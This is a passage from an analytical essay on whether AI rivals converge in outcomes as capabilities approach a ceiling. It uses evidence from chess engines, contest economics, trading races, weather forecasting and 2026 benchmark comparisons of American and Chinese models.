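| 1 against 2 | 55.4% | 38 | 84.1% |
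| 2 against 4 | 55.1% | 36 | 83.4% |
| 4 against 8 | 52.2% | 15 | 88.4% |
| 8 against 16 | 53.4% | 24 | 89.2% |

Doubling the time added fewer Elo points at the slower speeds, as one would expect near a ceiling, and draws became more common. However, the third match doesn't fit the downward trend. Each of the last three matches had only a few hundred games, so chance alone could easily shift each Elo figure by ten points. The Stockfish 14 results alone are too uncertain to establish the trend.

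The same series included ten other engines, rated from about 2,600 upwards, and their results make the case much stronger. All eleven gained less from the last doubling than from the first and drew more often at the slowest speed. The weaker programs also had more to gain. Wasp, rated about 2,900, gained 120 points from its first doubling and 71 from its last, and drew only about half its games even at the slowest speed.

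But small gains can add up. When one copy of Stockfish 14 had sixteen times as long as the other, it scored 66.8%, a lead of about 121 Elo points. At one second per move, Stockfish was still far enough from perfect play to lose heavily to a copy with more time. The high draw rate at equal times therefore doesn't show that extra computing power has become useless.

A larger match with Leela supports this. In *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11*, mmt (2020) played 1,000 games between two copies, one with 30 seconds plus one second per move and the other with half of each. The copy with more time won 158 games, lost 16 and drew 826. That is a lead of 49 Elo points, with a stated error of less than eight for each copy's rating. The advantage did not show in the 83% of games that were drawn, but the copy with more time won 91% of the rest.

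Both tests used games far faster than those in the championship or in correspondence play. They show diminishing returns to extra time in fast games, and the correspondence results suggest that the returns eventually become very small. None of these results directly measures how much improving the engine, rather than giving it more time, would help at five days per move.

### Games with a known ceiling, and games without draws

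Checkers is the clearest example of rivals meeting at a ceiling. Schaeffer and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked backwards from endings with ten or fewer pieces and forwards from the start until the two searches met. A program that uses their proof cannot lose from the normal starting position, however powerful its opponent. No chess engine has such a guarantee.

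A game can have a capability ceiling even if it never ends in a draw. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Exactly one player must succeed, so every game has a loser. With perfect play the first player always wins, so two perfect programs that alternate who starts will each win half the games and finish the match equal.

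Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards up to nine cells by nine. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, then levelled off as the programs approached perfect play. On the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time, a lead of about 120 Elo points. This lead is several times what Stockfish 14 gained from doubling its time per move, although training compute and time per move are different resources.

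Larger boards took more compute before play levelled off, with each extra row and column raising the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Two developers with unequal budgets might therefore both reach the ceiling on a small board and be equal there, while the same budgets would leave the richer one with a clear lead on a larger board.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that in two more games, Connect Four and Pentago, a program's playing strength grew as a power of its training compute when model size was the best for each compute budget. Strength is defined here so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If strength follows a power law, each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, and a leader with a constant compute ratio over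 its rival keeps the same odds of beating it.

This cannot continue all the way to perfect play, because a program that makes no mistakes cannot benefit from more compute. But until programs come near perfect play, the power law does not help a follower catch up. Researchers have solved both games and found that the first player can force a win in each, so when two programs both play perfectly, whichever goes first wins.

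A Go program can have a high rating and still have a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a Go engine far stronger than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat them. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

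The Elo formula gives each player one number and assumes that a higher number means a better chance against everyone. It cannot describe a cycle in which KataGo would easily beat an amateur, the amateur can beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Two developers with equally rated systems could therefore have very unequal results against each other if one had studied the other's system and trained against it. Modern Go rules also usually prevent ties by giving White compensation that includes half a point, so the weaker side cannot fall back on a draw.

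### Five conditions for a draw

The high draw rates of chess engines depend on the following conditions, and whether they hold outside games is a separate question.

1. *The sides start equal.* Both players have the same pieces, the same clock and nearly the same position, since White's first move is worth much less than a pawn. In the season 25 superfinal, the engines were almost equally strong, yet 18 of the 50 openings were unbalanced enough for White to win both games. Equal skill did not save the side with the worse start.

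2. *The rules stay fixed.* Developers have spent decades improving programs for exactly the same game, so their progress accumulates towards one limit. When DeepMind researchers studied altered versions of chess with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, they trained AlphaZero from scratch for each version. If one player could change the rules, or was the first to learn a new game, the other's approach to the old ceiling would be worth less.

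3. *The value of the game is a draw.* Checkers meets this condition and chess probably does. Hex, Connect Four and Pentago do not, and in those games perfect players take turns winning only if they also take turns going first. A contest that happens once, with a winning side built into the starting position, has no second game to even it out.

4. *Small errors do not change the result.* The engines can draw without playing perfectly because a drawn chess position remains drawn after many kinds of inaccuracy. The wider this margin, the sooner rivals become equal in results, and the less their equal results say about their skill. Unbalanced openings use up most of the margin in advance, which is why organisers choose them to find out who is better.

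5. *Nothing carries over from one game to the next.* After a loss, a chess engine gets all its pieces back. Suppose instead that the first decisive game settled everything, and that two rivals played at the rates in mmt's test, where one copy of Leela had twice the other's time. They would draw about five games on average, and then the copy with more time would win the whole contest with a probability of 91%.

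## Does the chess result carry over to open-ended competition?

Business, science, cyber conflict and war rarely meet all the conditions that let chess engines draw. Companies and countries rarely start from equal positions, they can often change what they are competing over, and many of their contests end with a loser. So rivals with nearly equal AI systems could still get very unequal results. The size of the gap depends largely on how much a small advantage raises the chance of winning.

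### Starting positions, rules, draws and lasting gains

Equal AI systems would not give two rivals equal money, territory, allies or customers. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, review the formulas that economists use to turn each side's effort into a chance of winning. One of them allows for an unequal start:

p_1 = a_1 · f(e_1) / (a_1 · f(e_1) + a_2 · f(e_2))

Here e_1 and e_2 are the two efforts, f is a function that rises with effort, and a_1 and a_2 measure how well each side turns effort into success. When the efforts are equal, f cancels out and the first side's chance of winning is a_1 / (a_1 + a_2). If a_1 is three times a_2, that chance is 75%. Making the AI systems equal would then move the first side's chance of winning towards 75%, rather than towards 50% as in chess.

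Chess players also cannot invent a new piece during a game, but companies can launch products that make old ones irrelevant, scientists can choose new questions, and network attackers can look for a way in that the defender never considered. Two developers might both reach the limit at finding known kinds of software flaw, but one could still get ahead by discovering a kind that neither had been looking for. Some limits do stay fixed, such as the speed of light, which no signal can exceed.

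Whether a contest can be drawn depends partly on whether the prize can be divided. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that p can stand for one side's chance of winning the whole prize or for its share of the prize. Two companies with equally good products might each get half the customers. If two laboratories make the same discovery a day apart, one might get the whole patent and the other nothing, even though p is 50% in both cases. A war can end in a stalemate, but a single attempt to break into a network usually either works or fails.

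Better AI would not necessarily make draws more common. Jia and colleagues give a formula for contests that may have no winner, which economists have applied to patent races:

p_1 = f_1 / (s + f_1 + f_2)

The constant s represents how hard it is to win at all. If both sides have a strength of 100 and s is 800, each wins 10% of the time and nobody wins the other 80%. If both strengths rise to 10,000, each wins 48% of the time and the share without a winner falls to 4%, since two much better research teams are more likely to find something. In chess between equally matched engines, the opposite has happened, and stronger engines draw more often. Whether draws become more or less common depends on whether extra capability helps more with winning or with avoiding defeat, which in war or cyber conflict means whether it helps more with attack or defence.

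Gains and losses usually last into the next round, too. A company can spend its profits on its next product, a stolen password may open other accounts, and an army that has lost its aircraft fights the next battle without them. For AI developers, capital and hardware could make such gains compound. Even in professional basketball, earlier results can affect how hard teams play later. Hao Jia tried to estimate contest formulas from National Basketball Association results, but left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then tend to rest their best players. He also left out regular-season games after March 31, because some teams might already know their final standing by then and try less hard.

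### How decisive is the contest?

The remaining condition is that small errors do not change the result. Economists can describe how far a contest meets it with a contest success function, a formula that turns two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. The best-known one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the strengths are x and y, the chance that the first side wins is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

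The exponent m sets how decisive the contest is. If one side has a strength of 100 and the other 99, the stronger side wins 50.3% of the time at m = 1, 52.5% at m = 10, and 73% at m = 100. At m = 1,000 it almost never loses. Jia and colleagues describe m as a measure of noise. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side always wins. When the chances are near even, the stronger side's chance of winning is roughly ½ + m·g/4, where g is its lead as a fraction. A 1% lead at m = 10 therefore raises that chance about as much as a 10% lead at m = 1.

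Game results give some values of m. In Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to m = 1 if compute is the measure of strength. When one copy of Leela had twice as much time as the other, its score corresponded to an m of about 0.4 if draws count as half a point, but about 3.3 if only decisive games count. The possibility of a draw therefore made the same small advantage matter much less.

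The S-shaped curve used earlier for a leader and a follower one year behind shows the effect on convergence most clearly. The table uses their performance on that curve as their strength and gives the leader's chance of winning.

| Year | Leader | Follower | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88.1 | 73.1 | 54.6% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 50.8% | 57.6% | 95.5% |
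| 11 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 50.1% | 51.1% | 60.4% |
| 13 | 99.97 | 99.91 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 51.4% |

In year nine the two systems differ by three points out of a hundred. At m = 1 this gap hardly affects the outcome, but at m = 100 the follower loses 19 times out of 20. Outcomes converge in every column, but they take longer to do so when the contest is more decisive. Near the ceiling the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so a tenfold increase in m delays near-equal outcomes by about 2.3 years. That could be long enough for the leader to win something it can keep.

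The combat equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War are at the far extreme. In one version, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the enemy's numbers, so the difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays constant. An army of 100 that fights 99 equally good opponents to the end wins with √(100² − 99²), or about 14, survivors. Hirshleifer treats this as the case in which m is infinite, because the larger force always wins. But Lanchester's equations leave out luck, which matters most when the armies are nearly equal.

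### Ratios, differences and the choice of scale

Hirshleifer's main objection to Tullock's formula was that it depends only on the ratio between the two sides. A side that commits nothing then loses everything, however little its opponent commits. He proposed an alternative based on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

This formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with k setting how decisive the contest is. At k = 0.04, a side with no strength still has a 1.8% chance against a side with a strength of 100. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on an open field with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form was better where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. For example, a defeated country may keep something because finding and seizing everything would take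 the victor a lot of effort.

The two forms also give different results if there is no ceiling. Suppose two rivals' strengths grow from 100 and 99 to 1,000 and 990. The ratio is unchanged, so in Tullock's formula the stronger side still wins 50.3% of the time at m = 1. In the difference form at k = 0.04, that side's chance of winning rises from 51% to 60%. If both sides approach the same ceiling, the difference goes to zero and the ratio goes to one, so the odds approach even in both formulas.

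Equal ability does not guarantee even odds if one side wants the prize more. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two players use the difference form with k = 0.04 and are equally effective, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The first player does best to spend about 66, and the second does best to spend nothing and accept a 6.7% chance of winning. Two countries with identical AI could be in a similar position if one cared far more than the other about a disputed territory.

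A harder problem is deciding how to measure strength, because m has no meaning until a scale is chosen. In the earlier example, two systems get 99.9% and 99% of steps right. If strength means accuracy, the better system is less than 1% stronger, and m must be 100 for it to win 71% of the time. It is ten times stronger if strength means task length, so an m of 0.4 is enough for the same win rate.

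For some contests, this choice of scale determines whether outcomes converge. In the earlier example, the follower's shortfall from the ceiling is always double the leader's. The leader's chance of winning approaches 50% if it depends on how much each side can do, but stays at two-thirds (with m = 1) if it depends on how many security holes each side has left open. Outcomes therefore converge along with capability only if the remaining errors stop mattering as they become rare. An opponent who searches for those errors can make them matter even when they are rare.

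### Trading races won by microseconds

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is a well-measured case where a trader with a tiny advantage takes the whole prize. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013), a draft of a paper published in 2015, studies two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the Chicago price jumps, offers in New York are briefly out of date, and the first trader to accept one makes a nearly certain profit. The exchange handles orders one at a time, so anyone who arrives second gets nothing.

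In 2010 the company Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between the two cities at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5, which made the cable obsolete. Light takes roughly 8 milliseconds to make the round trip, so traders had come within about half a millisecond of the physical limit.

Traders kept competing on speed even when they were very close to a shared physical ceiling, and the profits at stake did not shrink. Budish and colleagues found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded stayed about the same. They estimated that trading this one pair of investments was worth about $75 million a year to the fastest traders.

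Later researchers also observed the losers, whose failed orders are missing from ordinary market data. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about shares in its main index of 350 companies, for nine weeks in 2015. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, and these races made up about 22% of trading volume. An average race was worth only about £2, but the paper estimated the total at stake in the world's share markets at around $5 billion a year.

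A tiny lead usually decided a race, but no firm gained control of the market. The three leading firms won about 55% of the races and also lost about 66% (several firms can lose the same race). In about 4% of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers let an order that arrived slightly later win. Because there were hundreds of new races each day, nearly equal firms could share the profits over time. If ownership of the exchange had depended on a single race, a lead of a few microseconds would have decided it.

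Much of the value of being first came from the exchange's rules. Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders and matching them in an auction once a second. A lead of one millisecond would then help only when news arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, so by their model it would be worth a thousandth as much. Traders who had seen the same news would have to compete on price. An outside authority could make a technological lead almost worthless without slowing the leader down. No equivalent authority can impose such a rule on governments in conflict.

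### Weather forecasts and the limits of extra skill

In weather forecasting, by contrast, large improvements eventually make little difference. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow until they ruin the forecast. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the practical limit for useful day-to-day forecasts outside the tropics at around 10 days. Better satellites, computers and models had raised it from 7 days over the previous thirty years.

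To see how much further ahead forecasts could reach, researchers ran one of the world's best weather models many times from slightly different starting points. In some runs the starting differences matched the real uncertainty in current measurements, and in others they were a tenth as large. The smaller differences extended useful forecasts by up to five days. But 15 days ahead, even the runs with nearly perfect starting points predicted completely different weather. One predicted slightly mild conditions in northern Europe for a period in January 2016 that turned out to be severely cold. idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024) reports a similar estimate from other researchers, who expected that removing 80 to 90% of the initial uncertainty would add four or five days.

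According to the theory of the *butterfly effect*, very small errors in a weather forecast grow faster than large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and the total gain is finite. If errors instead always doubled every day and a half, each tenfold improvement would add another five days, without limit. If the theory is right, two rivals with very different abilities would be almost equally unable to predict the weather on a particular day next month.

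Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the butterfly effect, doubted that weather forecasts learned from past data could be skilful. One estimate was that this would take 10^30 years of data. AI models now rival the best physics-based ones after training on about 40 years of data, so the supposed ceiling on this approach was wrong.

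The same researchers found that the AI models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast-changing details, so the models learn how those details affect large weather systems but not how quickly errors grow. Pangu-Weather gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it moved forward 24 hours at a time. When it moved forward one hour at a time, errors grew more realistically and the useful range fell to 2.0 days. So even a very different method stopped being useful after about nine days on the measure Zhang and colleagues used.

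That doesn't prove that the limit is near. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports useful results at least 33 days ahead, after adjustments to the starting conditions. These were hindcasts, or predictions of weather that had already happened, so the researchers could make the adjustments knowing the outcome. They showed that a model can stay accurate for a month from some starting conditions, but not that a forecaster could find those conditions in advance. A model without the butterfly effect may also exaggerate how predictable the real atmosphere is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tested four newer AI models for this effect, concludes that such models need better physical constraints. The limit of weather prediction is still disputed, even though it has been studied heavily.

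A limit on forecasting also does not limit other skills, such as preparation. A government that cannot predict next month's storm can still build flood defences or keep emergency supplies ready, and a more capable AI might do these things better. But extra intelligence may add very little to a plan that depends on knowing exactly what a rival's leaders or a volatile market will do months ahead.

### Two views of how much cleverness can gain

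Some people think the real world allows so many strategies that no one will get near the ceiling. If the sevenfold rise in compute for each extra row and column of a Hex board continued, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take nearly 300 million times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. Real competition has no fixed board, and each new technology creates further options. A leader could therefore keep finding strategies that its rival had never met, even after both had mastered all the existing ones.

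The specially trained programs that beat the Go engine KataGo show how much can remain undiscovered even in a small, fixed game. Gundlach and colleagues, who otherwise expect AI systems to converge, accept that competitors in a game might keep moving apart. They compare such contests to running races, where a tiny difference in speed decides who wins. They add that diminishing returns may return once both sides approach perfect play, but people who hold the large-space view think that point is too far away to matter.

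The opposing view is that noise, delay and physical limits restrict what even a much cleverer competitor can gain. Suppose a research project needs 10 days of thinking and 90 days of experiments. An AI system that thinks ten times faster finishes in 91 days, and one that thinks infinitely fast still needs 90. A cleverer system might design better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for their results.

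Real plans must also survive late deliveries, broken equipment and people who misunderstand their instructions. A plan that tolerates such problems usually has many variations that work almost as well, so a less capable rival doesn't have to find the best one. This is perhaps the main reason to expect that near-equal AI systems would often get near-equal results, even if neither was close to perfect.

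Whether the chess result carries over depends on how much better the best strategies are than the ones a slightly weaker rival would find, and on whether luck hides the difference. The number of possible strategies does not settle the disagreement, since a lottery can have millions of possible tickets and no room for skill.

Luck helps the weaker side much less when a contest is repeated. If the stronger side has a 52.5% chance of winning each of a series of independent contests, it has about a 69% chance of winning most of 101 contests and a 94% chance of winning most of 1,001. A slightly better AI might therefore gain little reliable advantage in one war but a large one over thousands of trades or attempted break-ins. This makes the noise argument stronger for rare, all-or-nothing events than for business or cyber conflict, where competitors meet constantly. The argument is weaker still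 if losses can accumulate until the loser cannot recover.

### Evidence that would favour either view

Economists have few good estimates of how decisive real contests are. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers usually cannot observe effort directly, so they use substitutes such as casualties in civil wars or the number of soldiers. Morale, intelligence and logistics also affect battles, but they are hard to measure. It is also unclear what causes what, because a side may try harder or give up depending on how the contest is going.

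Experiments with AI systems could avoid some of these problems, since researchers can set the amount of compute exactly. They could give one copy of a system twice as much compute as another, have the two compete many times at simulated trading, network defence or military planning, and then repeat the experiment with better systems. If the copy with more compute kept winning by the same margin or a larger one, that would support the view that the ceiling is far away. If the margin shrank towards zero, as it seems to do for chess engines at long thinking times, that would support the view that extra capability soon stops giving an advantage.

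Replaying the same scenario with different random events would also help. If the better system won nearly every time, luck could not be offsetting its advantage. If the winner kept changing, small differences in capability would matter less in any single contest. Outside the laboratory, large and lasting gains by companies with only slightly better AI would suggest that a small lead can be decisive, provided those companies did not also start with more money or customers.

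A plateau in a simulation would be weaker evidence than continued improvement. The designers of a simulation fix its rules and leave out most of what people could do in the real world, so two systems might become equal because they had exhausted the simulation. But if the better system kept winning by larger margins within those narrow rules, it would be hard to argue that greater skill had stopped being an advantage in the real world, where there are many more options.

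## Are today's leads shrinking, and is a ceiling the reason?

The leading American AI companies now often overtake one another, while the best Chinese models have mostly stayed about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Top scores are still rising fast, so a general capability ceiling probably isn't what keeps leads short. But individual tests have a maximum score, and rival systems that both score close to it can look more equal than they are.

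### The lead among American companies

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests, or benchmarks, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has held the lead for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

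These figures are for individual models. A company's lead can last longer, because its new model often beats a record it already held. In Epoch's data, thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, but the lead passed from one company to another only five times. OpenAI held it for seven months of 2025, lost it to Google for a few weeks, and then held it for another six months until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

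The top two companies were very close in the data of 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points and OpenAI's best model 161.7, with 90% confidence intervals extending about three points either side. Google's best score was 157.1, xAI's 156.2 and Meta's 155.2. The Chinese company Moonshot scored 157.3, about level with Google.

### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer has published the parameters. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so comparisons between China and the United States overlap with comparisons between open and closed models.

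Epoch AI measures the open lag by taking the best open model on each day and finding the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 ECI points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The method favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of repeated samples of the test data. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the 2026 lag would be six months.

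Epoch AI found that China as a whole lagged the frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. American developers made every frontier model in that period. The table below uses Epoch's September 2026 scores for six models, each the best from China when it came out.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Points behind the best American model | Months since an American model first scored as high |
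|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

These figures make the follower look closer than it usually is, because they cover only the day it released a new model, not the months before its next one. They are also uncertain, since the interval around Kimi K3's score allows a lag of about three to seven months. Still, the lag was no shorter in 2026 than in early 2025, and the gap in points was wider.

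Government testers have found similar lags, and sometimes longer ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier on tests of cyber security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The best evidence that the lag is shrinking covers only cyber security. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the large jump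 in cyber ability that two closed models had made in April.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which came out in mid-July, beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the most capable American models in cyber tests. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The American models gained the power to run any code they chose in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did not in any.

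Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open model was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. This gives no sign that the lag kept falling after July, but it doesn't prove that the lag grew again, because the two organisations use different tests. In September, Epoch had also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

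### Why a gap of 3% can mean several months

News reports often give the gap between the US and China as a percentage, and some of these figures have fallen quickly. Using the public ranking LiveBench, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the American lead averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the figure was around 3% by October. Stanford University's AI Index put the lead at 2.7% for March.

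On some scales, the percentage gap between two models depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Kimi K3's ECI score is about 3% below Claude Fable 5's. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 8%, with no change in the models. On either scale, Kimi K3 matched what an American model had achieved more than four months earlier. A test scored from 0 to 100% avoids this problem, but its scores bunch together as models approach the maximum.

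Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind American ones, while people kept saying China was catching up. Both can be true if Chinese models keep reaching earlier American levels while American models keep improving.

### What each explanation predicts

Close scores could come from a ceiling, from diffusion (methods, models and skills spreading from the leader to others), or from a saturated test, where the best systems already score near the maximum. Each cause would produce a different pattern.

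| Explanation | Frontier | Time lag | Capability gap | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ceiling | Slows down | Can stay the same | Shrinks | Also show a slowdown |
| Diffusion | Keeps rising | Short and fairly steady | Grows or shrinks with the leader's pace | Show a similar lag |
| Saturated test | Appears to stop | Can seem to vanish | Appears to vanish | Still separate the models |

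Progress at the frontier has not slowed. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year.

This is evidence against a general ceiling near the present level, but not against a higher one. The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so progress can look steady for years before it slows. A benchmark index could also keep rising after the improvements stopped mattering much to users.

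If the time lag stayed the same, faster progress at the frontier should have widened the capability gap. With a seven-month lag, a leader gaining 6 points a year is 3.5 points ahead, and one gaining 14 is about 8 ahead. Chinese models were 7 to 8 points behind when Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Max came out in 2026. Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap to about 5 points, but one release is too little to establish a trend, and the frontier had kept rising.

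### Tests that have run out of room

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show that the apparent gap depends heavily on the test's difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
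| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

CAISI estimates each model's ability θ and each problem's difficulty δ from all the results together, using the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where p is the chance that the model solves the problem. On the scale that CAISI reports, every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds on any given problem are about 12 times as good. If DeepSeek has a 99% chance on an easy problem, GPT-5.5 has a 99.9% chance, and the two look equal. If DeepSeek has a 10% chance on a hard one, GPT-5.5 has a 58% chance. The difference in ability is the same in both cases.

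Saturation doesn't explain every close result. On FrontierScience the models are only 5 points apart, even though both have plenty of room to improve. Followers may really be closer in science, or they may have concentrated on the kinds of questions in well-known tests. DeepSeek's own published results showed V4 Pro to be about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at eight months, using a suite that included tests outsiders cannot see and committing to the whole suite before it knew the results.

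A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But part of the difference may come from how researchers run private tests. To keep the questions secret, they may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the developer's own.

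FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how quickly AI models can approach a perfect score on a hard test. The best score on its top tier, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in the meantime. But Tier 4 can no longer separate models that score in the high nineties.

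Test designers can restore the differences by making new tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch began tracking 22 more benchmarks in about two months, and that seven of the latest additions feed into the ECI. Epoch also developed a test called MirrorCode with the evaluation organisation METR, in which AI systems rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes working for weeks at a time. The best score in July was 56%.

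### When one index says the race is almost over

Artificial Analysis publishes a popular overall score for AI models called the Intelligence Index. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured how long open models took to match each level closed models had reached on it. The lag had been falling since summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 of the company's measures. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months over the whole period. The lag on the coding measure fell from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most of the others grew moderately. So the headline index could suggest a general convergence even though much of the progress came from coding.

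The index also shows the difference between a time lag and a capability gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2's score of 51 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. In late November, days before the lag was supposed to reach zero, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the wider gap came from changes Artificial Analysis had made to its tests in the meantime, which pushed the Chinese models slightly further back.

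Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against fitting a single line to these data. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and compare the models of each era on tests from that era. A closed developer jumps ahead at the start of an era, and others then work out what it did and catch up. They found that open models matched the closed model that began each new era in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

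Three eras give only two comparisons, which is weak evidence that the lag halves regularly. The measure also covers only the time an open model takes to match the first closed model of an era, and by then the leader has usually released something better. Followers can therefore copy each breakthrough faster than the last and still be just as far behind the current frontier.

### How followers catch up

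Chinese developers stay close behind American ones with much less computing power. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

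Followers catch up partly by copying methods. They can read published papers, talk to researchers, hire a rival's staff or work out from a finished product how it was built. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Simply knowing that something can be done also encourages others to fund their own attempts.

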